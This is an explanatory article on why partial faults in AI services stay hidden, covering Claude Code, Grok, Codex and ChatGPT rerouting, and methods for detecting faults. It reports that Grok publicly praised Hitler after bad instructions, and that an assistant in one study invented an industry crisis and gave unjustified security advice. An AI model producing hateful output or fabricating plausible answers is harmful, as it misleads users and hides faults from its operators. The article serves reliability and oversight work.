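Two unrelated experiments made the bug even harder to find. One changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages and ran only for staff, so employees weren't using quite the same system as customers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. As a result, even staff who tested the public version could return to a session after leaving it idle for an hour and find nothing wrong.

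Anthropic didn't explain how either experiment interfered with the deletion, and it didn't quantify "most". If the display change suppressed the bug in a random 90% of sessions, an engineer who tried five idle sessions would have had a 59% chance of never seeing the bug. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its own review tool. The tool found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code repositories, while Opus 4.6 missed it. The company promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version, and that it would slow the release of changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. It said that specific, reproducible examples from users had made the diagnosis possible.

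### Harmful instructions on one product route

A bad instruction can do much more damage than Claude Code's length limits did. On the social network X, people can mention @grok to get a public reply from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 8 July 2025, the @grok account praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI's explanation appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software that feeds the bot brought back a set of old instructions. Engineers noticed the bad replies the next morning and used ablation to find the lines responsible. One told the bot not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human, in an engaging way. When a discussion already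 contained hate speech, the bot matched it.

Grok's harmful output depended on both the product route and the surrounding posts. xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that people could still talk to the chatbot privately while the @grok account was frozen. That fits a fault limited to one route, although the evidence for the cause is xAI's own statement. Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts more of the blame on the model and the people provoking it. Both explanations may be partly right, since an instruction to match the tone of a discussion is most dangerous in a model that complies readily.

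The @grok update was live for 16 hours, while the Claude Code bug that deleted the assistant's earlier reasoning lasted more than two weeks. Anyone could read the @grok replies and see that they were unacceptable, but a programmer affected by the Claude Code bug would see only a series of questionable decisions.

### A security check that changes the model

The product layer can also change which model answers. Some users complained on Reddit that Claude Code delegated parts of their work to Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. In February 2026, OpenAI's Codex moved some users' requests to an older model because of suspected hacking.

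OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning it might remove major obstacles to large-scale hacking. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the precautions, which include sending some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model examines those more closely for harmful actions or high-risk techniques. OpenAI also tracks each account's record over time. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI warned that while it was still adjusting the checks, they might affect developers doing security work.

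A week later, a subscriber described the effect in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News. Codex had worked normally in the morning, then became much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that a completed response listed its model as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, although the subscriber was using GPT-5.3-Codex. The log did not include a reason for the change.

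OpenAI explained the reason in a reply that a user copied into *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's forum. Its security checks had moved some people to another model, and they could regain access by verifying their identity. The company also said it planned to add notices about the rerouting, so at that time it was evidently moving some people without telling them. The subscriber on Hacker News later wrote that the problem had returned despite verification.

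Such a check is bound to affect some innocent people. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the assistant responses that the second model flagged belonged in the dangerous category. OpenAI accepted this low precision to catch more dangerous requests, but the check still missed about 22% of the dangerous prompts in the set.

Ordinary traffic contains easier cases, but also far fewer attackers. Suppose that 100 of the invented fleet's 100,000 users are attackers, and that a check flags 80 of them along with 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag about 500 innocent people, or about six for every attacker it caught. Most of the users it restricted would be innocent, even though it was right about 99.5% of innocent users.

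By April 2026, Codex did show a notice when it rerouted a request, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post based on OpenAI's documentation and user reports. Repeated flags could lead Codex to reroute every request from an account. Vaughan cites a user who was flagged while reorganising a program's interface, without any security-related prompts. OpenAI's staff thanked the user and said the report would help them tune the classifier.

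Programs that use the API get a clearer signal. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that when suspicious activity passes a threshold, the service refuses access and returns a "cyber_policy" error code. This failure is easy to notice, but it can also affect people who did nothing suspicious. If a company doesn't label its requests by end user, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation's access because of one person's activity.

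For GPT-5.6, OpenAI described a milder measure that delays a suspicious request while an additional automated check runs. An account with many recent flags may get this check on every request, even those unrelated to security or biology, and activity in Codex can slow down the same person's ChatGPT. Users may choose to retry with a faster, weaker model, but OpenAI said the measure would not switch models silently.

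### GPT-5.5-mini in place of GPT-5.6

In the summer of 2026, some paying ChatGPT users found signs that the service had switched them to a different model without notice. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several subscribers who had chosen GPT-5.6 Pro reported the same mismatch in their browsers' records of data exchanged with the server. The records listed the chosen model as gpt-5-6-pro, but a field called "resolved_model_slug" contained gpt-5-5-mini. The screen still showed the Pro model and gave no notice of a usage limit. A thread earlier in the year, *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, had described a similar mismatch between two other models.

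The first complaint to OpenAI that the Pro thread mentions dates from 10 July. In August, people reported the same problem with GPT-5.6's Thinking mode. One user in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* recorded a request on 23 August whose data listed GPT-5.5-mini, and saw normal routing again on 26 August.

Some of these users ran small experiments. One person's account failed on different devices and networks, while a friend's account worked for five days on the same device. That points to the account rather than the equipment. But the person also bought subscriptions on new accounts and had the same trouble, so the history of a single account can't fully explain the failures. Another subscriber sent one difficult prompt to ChatGPT in five modes and ranked the answers without knowing which was which. Pro came last, below the fastest mode. With only one answer per mode, this ranking could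 easily have been chance.

Many users inferred from the logged data that the smaller model had written their answers. One writer in *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?* argued that the model name, speed and quality all indicated this. The name is the strongest evidence of the three because it appears in response data from OpenAI's servers. Some users also quoted the chatbot saying it was GPT-5.5-mini, but this is weak evidence because models often misidentify themselves. Users offered explanations for the switch that the logs don't support. Some suspected OpenAI of diverting computing power to new models, and others suspected a crackdown on shared accounts.

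Two people can see the same, correct model name and still be using different systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) states that from 6 August the name GPT-5.6 Sol referred to one version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and an earlier version in Codex and ChatGPT Work. A user comparing ChatGPT conversations with Codex or ChatGPT Work could therefore find a difference that no fault or restriction had caused.

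In *August 26 Update*, a subscriber reported that OpenAI had acknowledged and fixed a bug that unintentionally moved about 3% of Pro and Thinking turns (a turn is one message and its answer) to GPT-5.5-mini. The subscriber dated the fix to 25 August, which fits the recovery that another user saw the next day.

The other confirmation came from OpenAI's staff, who replied in the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*. They wrote that they had improved the behaviour, but that access to some models "may be temporarily limited based on account activity", even for paying subscribers. They said such limits would not stop completely, declined to give details of the account checks, and closed the thread. They didn't say which complaints came from the bug and which from the checks.

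The 3% figure makes a single random bug an unlikely explanation for all the complaints. If each turn had an independent 3% chance of being routed to the smaller model, the chance of five in a row would be about one in 41 million. Yet several people reported that almost every request went to the smaller model, some for weeks. Either the bug was concentrated in certain accounts, or many of these people had a restriction rather than the bug.

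One account in the August threads does seem to have been restricted. After four days of silent downgrades, its owner got a banner about suspicious activity and a possible intruder. The owner denied sharing the account and followed the security instructions, but remained limited to the smaller model. The July version of OpenAI's *Troubleshooting Model Feature Access Issues* had warned that failed logins or access from unknown locations might lead to a "temporary downgrade". Users could have known about the policy in advance, but many complained that nothing on the screen showed when it applied to them.

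### Faults, restrictions and mistaken restrictions

A person who gets GPT-5.5-mini instead of the model on the menu could be looking at any of three situations.

| Situation | Does the software follow the operator's rule? | Is this the kind of user the rule is for? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | No | There may be no rule | Repair the software |
| Deliberate restriction | Yes | Yes | The user changes behaviour, proves their identity or waits |
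| Restriction wrongly applied | Yes | No | Remove the flag and perhaps correct the check |

The bug behind the 3% of turns was a fault. Moving a user from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 is a deliberate restriction if the user is a real attacker, and a wrongly applied one if the user is rearranging buttons. Claude Code's lower default effort doesn't fit any row well. The software did what Anthropic intended, and users knew about the change and could undo it, but Anthropic later decided it was a mistake.

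When an operator deliberately restricts a user to a smaller model, its records may show nothing wrong, because the router applies its rule correctly, the smaller model answers promptly, and the server returns code 200. This isn't a gray failure, because there is no fault, even if the user is unhappy with the result. A wrongly applied restriction is a fault in the operator's policy or its checks, but it can leave the same records. To find it, the operator needs evidence that didn't come from the check, such as an appeal or a human review of a sample of flagged accounts.

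A public status page is of little use for detecting these faults. OpenAI's *Users unable to access chat support on help center*, a page on the company's status site, carries a warning that it reports availability in aggregate and that individual customers' experience may differ. A quick answer from the wrong model may not count as unavailability.

When a restriction is visible, the user at least knows what to dispute. In *Why is ChatGPT Pro temporarily limited on my account?*, a subscriber found the Pro model greyed out, with a message to contact support. The subscriber denied sharing the account, using a VPN or doing anything else that might explain the limit. The limit may well have been a mistake too, but the subscriber could see it without searching through network data.

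Operators could also attach a reason to every change of model, as the API already does with its "cyber_policy" error. Users could then appeal the stated reason, and operators could treat any change without one as a sign of a fault. OpenAI has a plausible motive for hiding what triggers a restriction, since attackers could use those details to avoid detection. Telling users that they have been moved to another model reveals much less, and Codex was already doing so by April 2026.

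## Why averages on a dashboard hide these failures

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults of 2025 and, at first, those of 2026. Operators mostly monitor a large service through fleet-wide averages: the error rate, the typical response time and, if anyone scores the answers, the success rate. A partial fault can leave all three almost unchanged, partly because of simple arithmetic.

### Dilution

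Suppose a fault affects a share $s$ of all requests and lowers their success rate from $p$ to $p-d$. The new average is

$$(1-s)\,p + s\,(p-d) = p - s\,d$$

The average therefore falls by the faulty group's share of requests multiplied by the drop in that group's success rate. In the invented fleet, the faulty group handles 2% of requests and its success rate falls by 10 points, so the average falls by 0.2 points, from 90.0% to 89.8%.

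The operator also doesn't know the average exactly. Scoring an answer costs money, because a person has to read it or another model has to judge it. If the operator scores a random 5,000 of the day's million answers, the standard error (the typical distance between the sample's success rate and the true one) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{5{,}000}} \approx 0.42 \text{ points}$$

The standard error is more than twice the size of the fall. An alarm set two standard errors below 90% would go off on about 6.5% of days with the fault, so the operator would wait about 15 days on average to catch it. The alarm would also go off on about 2.3% of days without the fault, or about once every 44 days. For the fall to equal three standard errors, the operator would have to score about 200,000 answers a day. Sampling equally from every server group and comparing the groups takes far fewer.

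The formula also shows why Anthropic's routing fault was hard to see. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, but if their success rate was 10 points lower, the average fell by only 0.08 points at first and 1.6 points in the worst hour. An operator who scores 5,000 answers a day scores about 208 an hour, which gives an hourly standard error of 2.1 points. Even the 1.6-point drop is smaller than that, so it might have looked like normal variation.

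Dilution can hide complete outages too. Chen and colleagues describe an alarm in Microsoft's cloud that goes off when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. If the invented fleet had such an alarm on its overall failure rate, one server group could refuse every request and raise that rate by only 2 points. A lower threshold would catch this but would also cause more false alarms, which already made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 3.8% in its other cloud services.

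Failures in low-traffic parts of a service are especially easy to miss. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analyses 156 serious incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. About 96% affected only one endpoint, the address to which customers send requests for a particular model. The researchers took this as a sign that the company contained faults well, but a fleet-wide average would have diluted nearly all of these incidents. They list low traffic among the causes of late detection. A quiet endpoint barely affects the fleet-wide average and produces too few requests for engineers to judge it quickly on its own.

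### Changes in what people ask

The average also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a healthy model succeeds on 95% of short questions and 75% of coding tasks. On Monday, three-quarters of requests are short questions and the rest are coding tasks, so the average success rate is 90%. Later in the week, a fault lowers both success rates by 2 percentage points. On Saturday, when most programmers are off work, nine in ten requests are short questions, and the average rises to 91% despite the fault.

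| | Short questions | Coding tasks | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, no fault | 7,125 of 7,500 (95%) | 1,875 of 2,500 (75%) | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) |
| Saturday, with the fault | 8,370 of 9,000 (93%) | 730 of 1,000 (73%) | 9,100 of 10,000 (91%) |

The service got worse at both kinds of request, yet its average rose. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If $w_i$ is the share of requests of kind $i$ on Monday, $p_i$ is their success rate, and $w'_i$ and $p'_i$ are the same quantities on Saturday, then the change in the average is

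$$\sum_i w_i\,(p'_i - p_i) \;+\; \sum_i (w'_i - w_i)\,p'_i$$

Worse answers took away 2 points and the new mix added 3, producing the 1-point rise.

A change in the mix of requests can also lower the average when nothing is broken. If coding tasks grow from 25% to 35% of requests, the average falls from 90% to 88%, and engineers may spend days looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

Even a tiny shift in the mix of requests can hide a fault. The two success rates differ by 20 points, so if 1% of all requests change from coding tasks to short questions, the average rises by 0.2 points, which would completely hide the fault in the invented fleet. Scoring more answers wouldn't help, because the shift is not a sampling error. The operator could apply Monday's mix to Saturday's success rates, which gives 88% and reveals the fall. But this only corrects for differences that the operator records.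 If programmers start to bring harder problems, the success rate for coding tasks will fall and the operator will not learn why from this correction.

Sometimes the fault itself changes the mix of traffic. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that during outages in G Suite, Google's set of office applications, some people give up and send fewer requests, while some programs retry repeatedly. Suppose that routing in the invented fleet is sticky by user and that the 2,000 people in the faulty group send half as many requests. Their share of traffic then falls to about 1%, and the average recovers to 89.9%. If they all leave, the average returns to 90%.

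### Counting people instead of requests

An average over requests gives the most weight to the users who send the most. In one set of Google's data, the most active 1% of users produced 62% of all events. A fault that affected the other 99% of users would have affected only 38% of events.

Hauer and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called user-uptime, which treats each of a person's requests as a check on whether the service works for that person. The time from a successful request to the next request counts as uptime, and the time from a failed request to the next counts as downtime. Long gaps count as neither, since the person has probably stopped using the service. For Gmail the limit is 30 minutes, because 99% of the gaps between a user's requests are shorter than that. The measure adds up the time for all users:

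$$\text{user-uptime} = \frac{\sum_{u} \text{uptime}(u)}{\sum_{u} \big(\text{uptime}(u) + \text{downtime}(u)\big)}$$

For example, a person opens a document successfully at 10:00. Requests at 10:10, 10:11 and 10:12 fail, and requests at 10:20 and 10:30 succeed. Over those 30 minutes, the service was up for 20 minutes, or 67% of the time, but only half of the six requests succeeded. The two retries lowered the share of successful requests but didn't make the outage any longer. The share of successful requests can also be higher than the uptime. In slides about user-uptime at Pinterest, Mukherji (2021) gives an example in which two of three requests succeed but the service is up for only a quarter of the time.

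Retries caused a misleading alarm at Google. Gmail seemed to work much worse for one customer with more than 100,000 users than for everyone else. A few of those users had installed an outside application to copy their mailboxes, and it couldn't handle large mailboxes and kept retrying without a pause. These retries sharply lowered the share of successful requests, even though nearly all of the customer's users were unaffected. User-uptime reflected the users' experience much more accurately.

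User-uptime has two weaknesses for detecting partial faults. Hauer and colleagues describe it as weighing users equally, but the formula adds up minutes, so someone who works in Gmail all day counts for more than someone who checks it twice. User-uptime is also still an average, and because everyone in the invented fleet sends ten requests a day, averaging over people gives the same 89.8% as averaging over requests.

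The fault is much easier to see in a count of badly served users than in the average success rate. Over 30 days, each user in the invented fleet gets 300 answers. When the fleet is healthy, about 24 of the 100,000 users get 50 or more bad answers, but with the fault and routing that is sticky by user, about 1,900 do. That is roughly an eighty-fold increase, while the average success rate falls by 0.2 points. However, this count requires a score for every answer, and an operator who scores 5,000 answers a day has only one or two per user by the end of the month.

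Averages over time hide faults in a similar way. Google's Drive and Hangouts once had the same availability over a month. Hauer and colleagues looked for the minute when each service's availability was worst, then the worst hour and so on, up to the whole month. Hangouts had one bad episode of about four hours, while Drive had short interruptions throughout the month. Engineers could improve Hangouts by preventing one kind of incident, but Drive would keep failing until they found the cause of its interruptions.

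### Error codes and response times that look normal

To calculate user-uptime, an operator needs to know whether each request succeeded. That is fairly clear when someone opens an email. For an AI service, the easiest record to use is the HTTP status code, which is usually 200 even when the answer is bad.

Public status pages have the same limitation and dilute partial failures further. According to a notice on *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), OpenAI's aggregate availability figure covers "all tiers, models and error types", so it combines users on different plans and with different models. Staff can post a separate warning once they know of a partial problem, as they did in *Increased latency for Codex compaction for a subset of users* (2026), but that warning didn't give the size of the subset.

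Response times can even improve when answers get worse. Anthropic's lower default effort setting in Claude Code would have looked like a success on a graph of response times alone.

Pandey and Singh stress-tested a gateway and measured how far quality can fall while status codes still indicate success. When five sessions ran at once, conversations stayed almost perfectly intact. With 100 sessions, the share that stayed intact fell to about 28%, yet every request still returned code 200. The software had mixed up the histories and sent the model fragments of other conversations.

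Users of another gateway reported a silent failure. A model can ask an application to do two things at once, such as open two files. It sends the instructions in small pieces, each numbered to show which instruction it belongs to. The gateway numbered every piece 0, so the application joined the two instructions into one meaningless string and saved it in the conversation history. An error appeared only on the next turn, and it looked like a network problem.

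Microsoft's records show that error codes catch many other faults. Automatic monitoring detected about 74% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues analysed. However, their breakdown by HTTP error code accounts for all 156 incidents, so the collection apparently includes none in which a bad answer was the only symptom. Either such incidents were rare, or staff didn't notice them or didn't classify them as serious. In Chen and colleagues' Microsoft data, which did include bad answers, people reported more than a third of the AI incidents. Monitoring was also less varied in the AI services than in the other services, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74.

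### Models that cover for a fault

Even a direct test of quality can miss a fault if the model repairs the damage, as Claude often did during the faults of 2025. The repairs shrink the measured drop, and averaging across the fleet shrinks it further. If a fault spoils an extra 10 of every 100 tasks in one group of the invented fleet, and the model repairs 8 of them, the group's success rate falls by 2 points and the fleet's by 0.04 points. Users still wait for the repairs and may pay for the extra tokens. Counting steps or tokens per task might therefore reveal a fault that does not show in the final scores.

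A model can also turn an error into a plausible answer, as the personal assistant in Wu's study did when it invented an industry crisis. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 automatic tests of its code and 827 other checks. A single malformed character in text from the web cut a request short, and the model service rejected the request with error 400. A logging function wrote the error message to the channel that the program used for data, so the next step received error messages instead of summaries of notes. Its instructions were to find connections between the summaries, and it produced an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models. The most important repair was to send the log messages to a different channel.

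In another incident, the software saved an automatic system alert in the chat history as if it were an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question thirty-six minutes later, the assistant replied that it had received a task about the alert. It also told the user to change a security setting on the computer, though nothing in the conversation justified this advice.

Ordinary code can also hide a failure. When the model failed to produce a weekly review, a simple backup program filled the page with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written the review. A dashboard based on that record would have shown a perfect success rate, and the page looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

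The failures in Wu's study went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. How long a failure lasted depended less on the code's complexity than on whether any test covered the place where it happened. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them, while checks added afterwards would block at least half of the recurrences in 13 cases.

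Wu later added a language model that reviewed the previous day's output. It found real problems, including an invented claim, but it also flagged a complete text as cut off. Wu and an AI collaborator classified all 22 incidents without independent reviewers, and only four involved invented content.

### How many failures are silent

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls a system "evaluation-blind" to a failure if its measurements look the same as when it is healthy and no other signal in use shows a difference. The blindness is structural if none of the available signals could reveal the failure, and incidental if one could but nobody has set up the measurement. In the invented fleet, the blindness is incidental, because separate success rates for the 50 groups would reveal the fault.

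Bajaj collected 36 AI incidents from verifiable public sources, such as court documents and company postmortems, and classified 19 of them (53%) as silent. In these cases no alert went off, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

| Type of failure | Silent incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 0 of 4 |
| Integration of the model with other software | 4 of 10 |
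| Change in the model's behaviour | 2 of 4 |
| Safety and compliance | 8 of 13 |
| Evaluation | 5 of 5 |

The evaluation failures are silent by definition because they are failures in the measurements themselves. Without them, the share of failures that are silent falls to 14 of 31, or 45%.

The 53% is not an estimate for AI services in general, because public sources mostly cover severe incidents. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second engineer labelled only the type of failure, for 20 incidents, and agreed with Bajaj on all of them. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, in which faulty accounting software that was not an AI system in the usual sense led to wrongful prosecutions. Few of the incidents resemble a partial fault in a serving fleet. The four infrastructure failures come closest, and none of them was silent, but a silent one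 would be much less likely to reach the public record.

### What averages are good for

Averages work well when a fault affects everyone. If the success rate falls by 2 points in every group of the invented fleet, the fall is nearly five standard errors in one day's sample of 5,000 answers. Comparing the groups with each other would miss the fault, because their success rates all fell by the same amount.

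Alarms on averages also save time when they do go off. Chen and colleagues found that 90.7% of the AI incidents reported by monitors went to the right team on the first attempt. Engineers resolved these incidents faster than those reported by people, partly because the alerts often included a link to instructions.

Two imperfect averages can reveal more together than either does alone. Google Drive's availability fell on day 4 of one month and stayed low until day 26. On separate graphs of successful requests and user-uptime, this looked like one long incident. When engineers plotted both measures on the same graph, they saw the lines separate on day 18. An attempted fix for the original fault had introduced a new one that changed how users' software behaved, so the engineers could stop looking for reasons the original fault had persisted.

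## Sending test prompts through every route

An operator can test each part of the fleet directly, rather than rely on fleet-wide averages, by sending it requests with known good answers. Many ordinary web services do something similar, using a program that requests a page every few seconds and checks the status code. An AI operator also has to score the answer. Since healthy models sometimes answer badly, the operator needs many test prompts to learn much about one server group.

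### Building the test

The operator starts by listing the routes. The invented fleet has 50 server groups, but a route also includes the application, and the user's plan and settings can change what happens along it. With three applications, four plans and two effort settings, there would be 1,200 combinations, and sending 200 prompts through each would take 240,000 requests. Sending 200 prompts to each server group and varying the other attributes at random would take only 10,000, including about 2,500 for each plan and 5,000 for each effort setting. A fault that occurs in only one combination would be hard to see, because each combination gets only about eight prompts.

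Next, the operator chooses a fixed set of prompts whose answers a program can check, such as coding tasks with hidden tests or maths problems with a single numerical answer. Every group gets the same set, so no group looks worse just because its questions were harder. The operator also directs each prompt to a specific group, for example by using the group's private address or a label that determines the routing.

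A program then scores the answers and compares each group with a reference, such as a group that engineers have checked by hand. If a group scores too low for chance to easily explain, the program alerts an engineer and lists the prompts that failed.

### Why the public address is not enough

A test prompt sent to the address that customers use checks only the route it takes. With random routing, about 4 of 200 such prompts would reach the faulty group in the invented fleet. If routing is sticky by user, all 200 prompts from one test account go to the same group, which has a 98% chance of being healthy. The operator could repeat the test from that account every hour for a month and never reach the fault. The operator would need 149 randomly assigned accounts for a 95% chance of reaching the faulty group, and about 225 on average to reach all 50 groups.

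Test prompts pinned to a server group bypass the router's decision, so they would have missed Anthropic's misrouting of August 2025. The operator also needs to send some prompts through the public address and record which group answered each one. If a short prompt should never reach a long-context server, engineers can see the mistake in that record without scoring the answer. At that fault's initial rate of 0.8%, 373 independent prompts would give a 95% chance of catching at least one misrouted request.

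### Realistic sessions, settings and accounts

Tests should include long and interrupted sessions. To catch the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning after an idle hour, a test could give Claude a reason to leave a certain setting alone, wait 61 minutes, and then request a change that would be easiest to make by altering that setting. Waiting uses almost no computing power, so an operator could run many such tests at once.

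Test prompts also have to run on the same software that customers use. Two experiments hid that bug from Anthropic's staff, and test accounts enrolled in the same experiments would have missed it too. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

Some faults build up with use, such as a bug in one version of LiteLLM's gateway software that appeared only after extended use. LiteLLM runs a test that sends requests continuously for three hours through the same HTTP client, the part of a program that manages its web connections. The test passes if fewer than 1% of requests fail, so it probably wouldn't catch bad answers that arrive with HTTP status code 200, which signals success.

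Test accounts should also differ in age, plan and past activity. A new staff account with no history would never have reached the older model to which OpenAI moved suspected hackers. The test should record which model answered, because one wrong model name is clear evidence of a switch, while a fall in quality takes many answers to establish.

### Refusals and other safety behaviour

A fault can make a model less safe without making it less capable. In July 2025, the @grok account on X received bad instructions that coding prompts would probably not have revealed. Harmful prompts in Grok's private chat might not have revealed them either, because the fault seems to have been limited to the route on X. Each route therefore needs its own set of harmful requests that the service should refuse. It also needs harmless requests on similar subjects, such as how to store bleach safely, to detect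 a filter that blocks too much.

If a route refuses all 300 harmful test prompts, the operator can be about 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1% of prompts of that kind. (If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%.) But the test can miss a failure in either the model or the filter, because the other may still block the prompts. For example, if the filter stops working on one route, the model may still refuse nearly every harmful prompt, and the route will pass. The operator should therefore also check that the filter recorded a decision on each prompt.

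An account that sends hundreds of harmful prompts may trigger the service's security checks. The service may then move the account to a weaker model, and the operator will unknowingly be testing that model. Exempting test accounts from the checks prevents this, but then the tests no longer cover what users face.

### How many prompts each group needs

Suppose the reference group has success rate $p_1$ and the tested group has success rate $p_2$. A standard approximation for the number of prompts needed in each group is

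$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of declaring a difference when none exists, and $1-\beta$, the power, is the chance of detecting a real one. For a two-sided error rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% then requires $7.85 \times 0.25 / 0.01$, or about 200 prompts per group. Detecting a fall to 89%, one-tenth as large, takes about 75 times as many prompts because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

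| Success rate falls from 90% to | Prompts per group | Prompts for all 50 groups | Share of a day's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 85% | 680 | 34,000 | 3.4% |
| 88% | 3,840 | 192,000 | 19% |
| 89% | 14,750 | 737,500 | 74% |

At $3 per million tokens and 1,000 tokens per prompt, including the answer, a sweep of 10,000 prompts costs about $30, and one that can detect a one-point fall costs about $2,200. Realistic coding sessions could easily use a hundred times as many tokens. Running even the smallest sweep in the table every hour would add 24% to the fleet's traffic.

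Each healthy group also has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse than the reference by luck, so fifty comparisons produce about one false alarm per sweep even when the whole fleet is healthy. The operator can retest any suspicious group with new prompts or set a stricter limit. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per group keeps the chance of any false alarm in a sweep below 5%, but requires about 430 prompts per group instead of 200.

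### Comparing the same prompts

The sample-size formula treats the two groups' results as independent. But when both groups answer the same prompts, those that are hard for one group tend to be hard for the other, and the operator can use this correlation to detect smaller falls.

Suppose the reference group gets 900 of 1,000 prompts right and the tested group gets 880. If the operator treats these as independent samples, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 1.4 points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time, so the operator would probably ignore it.

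A closer look shows that 40 prompts turned from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. McNemar's test uses only these changes. If $b$ prompts turned wrong and $c$ turned right, its statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-20)^2}{60} \approx 6.67$$

If the two groups were equally good, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 6.67 about 1% of the time, so the drop is significant.

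How much pairing helps depends on $f$, the share of prompts whose scores change. Detecting a small fall of $d$ takes roughly $7.85\,f/d^2$ prompts. If 6% of scores change, detecting a one-point fall takes about 4,700 prompts, compared with 14,750 without pairing. But if every prompt had a fresh 90% chance of success on each run, about 18% of scores would change by chance and pairing would save almost nothing. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw and much of this variation, although some tests should still use customers' settings.

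In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler and colleagues at Amazon applied an exact one-sided version of the test to several language models. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. They first made four changes that should in theory be harmless, such as repeating the run or using an older type of GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of scores changed, but the test correctly found no loss of quality.

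The tests also covered compressed versions of the model, which save memory by storing numbers less precisely. Storing the model's weights as 4-bit numbers lowered accuracy by 1.73 points. Using 8-bit numbers for the attention step and the stored intermediate results lowered it by 0.79 points, a drop that would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 tries. Another 8-bit version changed almost as many scores, but it raised about as many as it lowered, so the test did not flag it. Counting only how many scores changed would have made the two 8-bit versions look about equally bad.

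The smallest fall that the researchers highlight was 0.3 points, in a larger Llama model. With all the benchmarks pooled, chance alone would produce such a result 2.5% of the time. This is fairly weak evidence, because they made 17 such comparisons and one could easily give a result like this by luck. A 4-bit version of the same model fell from 57% to 18%. A spot check with other software showed a much smaller loss, suggesting a bug in vLLM, the program running the model.

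Like a fleet-wide average, pooling benchmark results can dilute a fault that affects only one kind of task. The researchers therefore also found the benchmark with the most significant fall and simulated how often chance alone would produce a fall at least that significant. For one compressed version, overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, which was indistinguishable from noise in the pooled test, but chance produced a fall as significant as its worst one in only 1.4% of simulations. An operator could apply the same method to separate sets of coding, long-document and refusal prompts.

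Kübler and colleagues also found a way to shorten the tests. They ran the original model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers. It got 5,604 questions right every time or wrong every time. Removing these questions cut the benchmark nearly in half but kept 86% of the changed scores for one compressed model and 89% for another. This works well for detecting slight losses of precision. But a routing or prompt fault might make the model fail questions it normally gets right, so a fleet test should keep some of those.

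### Recomputing tokens on a trusted server

Operators can also check the model's calculation rather than its final answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a trusted server running the same model. The production server provides the input, answer, settings and seed, a number that determines the random choices. The trusted server processes the input and answer together in one pass, which is several times faster than generating the answer token by token.

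Many serving programs draw a token by adding random noise $g_i$ to each token's score $z_i$ and choosing the token with the highest $z_i + T g_i$, where $T$ is the temperature. With the same seed, the trusted server adds the same noise. If it would choose token $v$ and the production server chose token $c$, the gap between them is

$$\delta = (z_v + T g_v) - (z_c + T g_c)$$

The gap is zero when both servers choose the same token, which happened more than 98% of the time in the experiments. If rounding reverses the order of two nearly tied tokens, the gap is very small. A large gap means the production server chose a token well behind the trusted server's choice. The operator caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with those from healthy servers.

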